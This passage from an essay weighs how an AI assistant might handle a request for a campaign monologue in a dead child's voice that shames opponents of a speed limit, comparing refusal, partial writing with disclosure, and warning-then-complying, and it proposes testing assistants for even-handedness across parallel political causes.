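One clear advantage of equal access is that it could help unpopular causes. Mill thought that abusing opponents worked only for the prevailing opinion, because a minority that insults the majority damages its own cause. A victim's voice could give unpopular causes some of the same protection. That could make debate fairer or merely nastier, depending on how quickly audiences learn to ignore the accusation. For now, premise 4 depends on a guess about how quickly they will.

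### Between writing it and refusing

An assistant could write the girl's story but leave out the line that shames dissenters. This won't reliably protect the councillor, because the volunteer can put the line back in seconds. But the campaign would have to write that line itself, and it would still get most of what it needs. The assistant should say what it has left out, because quietly weakening the script would deceive the volunteer.

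The difference can come down to one sentence. Here is a closing line that does what the volunteer asked:

> I was nine, and I was nearly home. Anyone who votes no tonight cares more about getting to work on time than about me.

And here is one that invites a reply:

> I was nine, and I was nearly home. If you think a lower limit is the wrong answer, please say so tonight and tell us what you would do instead.

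Both versions keep the most painful detail. After the first, a councillor who brings up the junctions has to defend her character before she can talk about lighting, but after the second, she is doing what was requested in the recording.

The second line isn't perfectly fair either. A councillor who thinks the present risk is acceptable has no alternative to offer, and would find "tell us why" easier to answer. The invitation also needs to be sincere. If the parents don't want to hear objections, or the chair goes straight to the vote, the invitation becomes another way of making opponents look bad.

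The assistant could also state its concern and then comply. Stanbury and colleagues argue that a complicit person owes a "moral response", which can be as modest as explaining their role and raising concerns as best they can. The response has to be meaningful, so a stock warning attached to every sad speech wouldn't count. It would be more useful to warn the volunteer that the accusation may make the councillors it targets more resistant and keep others from pointing out a problem with the plan.

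An assistant that warns the user and then writes the accusation anyway is no less complicit, and the warning proves it knew what was wrong. On Stanbury and colleagues' account, though, a serious response can affect how much blame it deserves overall. Speechwriters are in the same position when they confront a client, lose the argument and write the speech.

Requiring consent guards against wronging the family, while requiring a label guards against deceiving the audience. The assistant can at least ask whether the parents have read this script and not just agreed to the idea. A label isn't always enough, since the American Association of Political Consultants bans deepfakes meant to mislead voters even when they carry a disclaimer (AAPC, 2023). The approved monologue probably isn't meant to mislead anyone, so the ban wouldn't cover it.

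### Changing the victim

The earlier check, giving both sides of the speed-limit debate the same script, also works across causes. Each of the following campaigns wants a labelled monologue of one minute, has the consent of whoever can give it, and wants opponents to look heartless:

| Who speaks | What the campaign wants | An objection that the accusation would make costly |
|---|---|---|
| A boy shot at school | A ban on the type of rifle used | The ban would save few lives |
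| A woman murdered by a man who was in the country illegally | Faster deportations | Many people who have harmed nobody would lose their homes |
| A man killed by a police officer at a traffic stop | Tighter limits on the use of force | Officers would hesitate when somebody else was in danger |
| A woman who died after a hospital refused her an abortion | Repeal of an abortion ban | The law should protect the fetus and make the emergency exception clearer |
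| A child who would have been born but for an abortion | An abortion ban | The woman should make that decision |

A tester would send each request many times, because a model's answers to the same request vary. The tester would also compare the tone, since an assistant might write the rifle monologue with feeling and the deportation monologue flatly, with two paragraphs of warnings, or the other way round.

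Mill recommended that human readers do the same and condemn unfairness on whichever side they find it, "not inferring these vices from the side which a person takes". Anyone can try this by imagining the same accusation in the monologue they like most and then in the one they like least.

The comparison works only if the scripts are alike. If the murdered woman calls migrants killers, an assistant has a further reason to object, because the script blames a whole group for one man's crime. Objecting for that reason isn't bias against the cause, as long as the assistant also objects when the man at the traffic stop calls all police officers murderers, or the boy says the same of gun owners.

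The last case is the hardest, because the two sides disagree about whether there is a victim. Opponents of abortion believe a child has died, while many supporters of abortion rights think nobody has. An assistant takes a side if it refuses because it thinks a fetus can't be a victim, or if it declares that the speaker was a murdered child. It could instead label the voice as imagined by the campaign and leave out the claim that anyone who disagrees is heartless, as it would for the woman the hospital turned away.
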